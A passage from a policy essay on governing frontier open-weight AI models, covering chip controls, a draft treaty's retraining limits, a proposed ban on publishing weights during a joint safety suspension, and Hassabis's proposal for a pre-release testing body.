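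Chip controls do more to delay the next model than to stop existing ones. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chips worked well for running models, but that their makers were struggling with training. DeepSeek already runs V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips and has published the code it uses to do so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. The US government therefore couldn't suspend Chinese services by withholding American chips, and the Chinese government would have to order the suspension.

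Scher and colleagues accept in their draft treaty that governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. The treaty would instead ban anyone from retraining an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. That would prevent large improvements but not the removal of safeguards, which takes far less computing. Old models could keep running in monitored data centres, but the operator would have to switch off the chips if inspectors couldn't verify what they were doing. Members could also bar non-members from renting their chips or using their AI services.

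Anyone could keep 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, with a combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. That is easily enough for V4.1 Flash but too little for Kimi K3.1 Pro, even at 4 bits, though heavier compression might make it fit. A treaty written to limit training would therefore bring most full-size copies of the strongest open model into monitored buildings, but someone could still run a slightly weaker model in an office.

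### A ban on publishing during a suspension

Since nobody can recall published weights, the best time to act is before publication. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for 12 days before it released the weights. If testers had found a serious fault in that time, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. Alder and Birch could add a clause like this:

> From the moment either firm asks the tester to investigate a fault until both firms may restart, neither will publish, or give to a new customer, the weights of its affected model or of any model that scores at least as high on the tester's hacking tests.

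The clause takes effect at the time of the request because a firm that expected a suspension might otherwise publish its weights the day before. The usual threat to restart is also a weak deterrent, because if Birch publishes its weights, Alder can switch its own model back on but can't undo the publication. Birch would therefore need to post a large bond that it would forfeit by publishing.

A ban on publishing weights would also favour Alder. Alder never publishes its weights, so the ban would barely affect it, while Birch may depend on outside hosts to spread its model. In return, Birch could reasonably ask Alder not to launch any new hosted model during the suspension.

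China may soon have a law it could use to enforce such a clause. Its commerce ministry has proposed requiring government approval before companies share frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert think many people overreacted to the proposal, because open-source technology would get automatic approval. Beijing could stop granting automatic approval during a joint suspension.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

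In July 2026, soon after the government's dispute with Anthropic, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed testing models before release. The United States would set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Developers of the most capable models would at first volunteer them for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

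The rules Hassabis proposes could apply to open and closed models from any country. Testing before release matters most for open models, because it is the last chance to withhold them. Hassabis also wants developers to work with the proposed body on critical flaws found after release. A developer can install a fix for every user of a hosted model, but can only offer one to people running an open model. The body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough, but the proposal doesn't mention suspending models already in use.

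Less capable models would be exempt, and the body would regularly update the tests for which models count as frontier. If it raised the threshold as the best models improved, an open model seven months behind them might escape review even though it could do everything that had alarmed the government seven months earlier. A fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would avoid this.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that open-source developers would also find certification harder than large companies with lawyers and government contacts. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive Hassabis offers is access to the American market. That might persuade a company that sells its model to American businesses, but it would have less effect on one that gives its weights away, because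 Americans could still download them from a website abroad.
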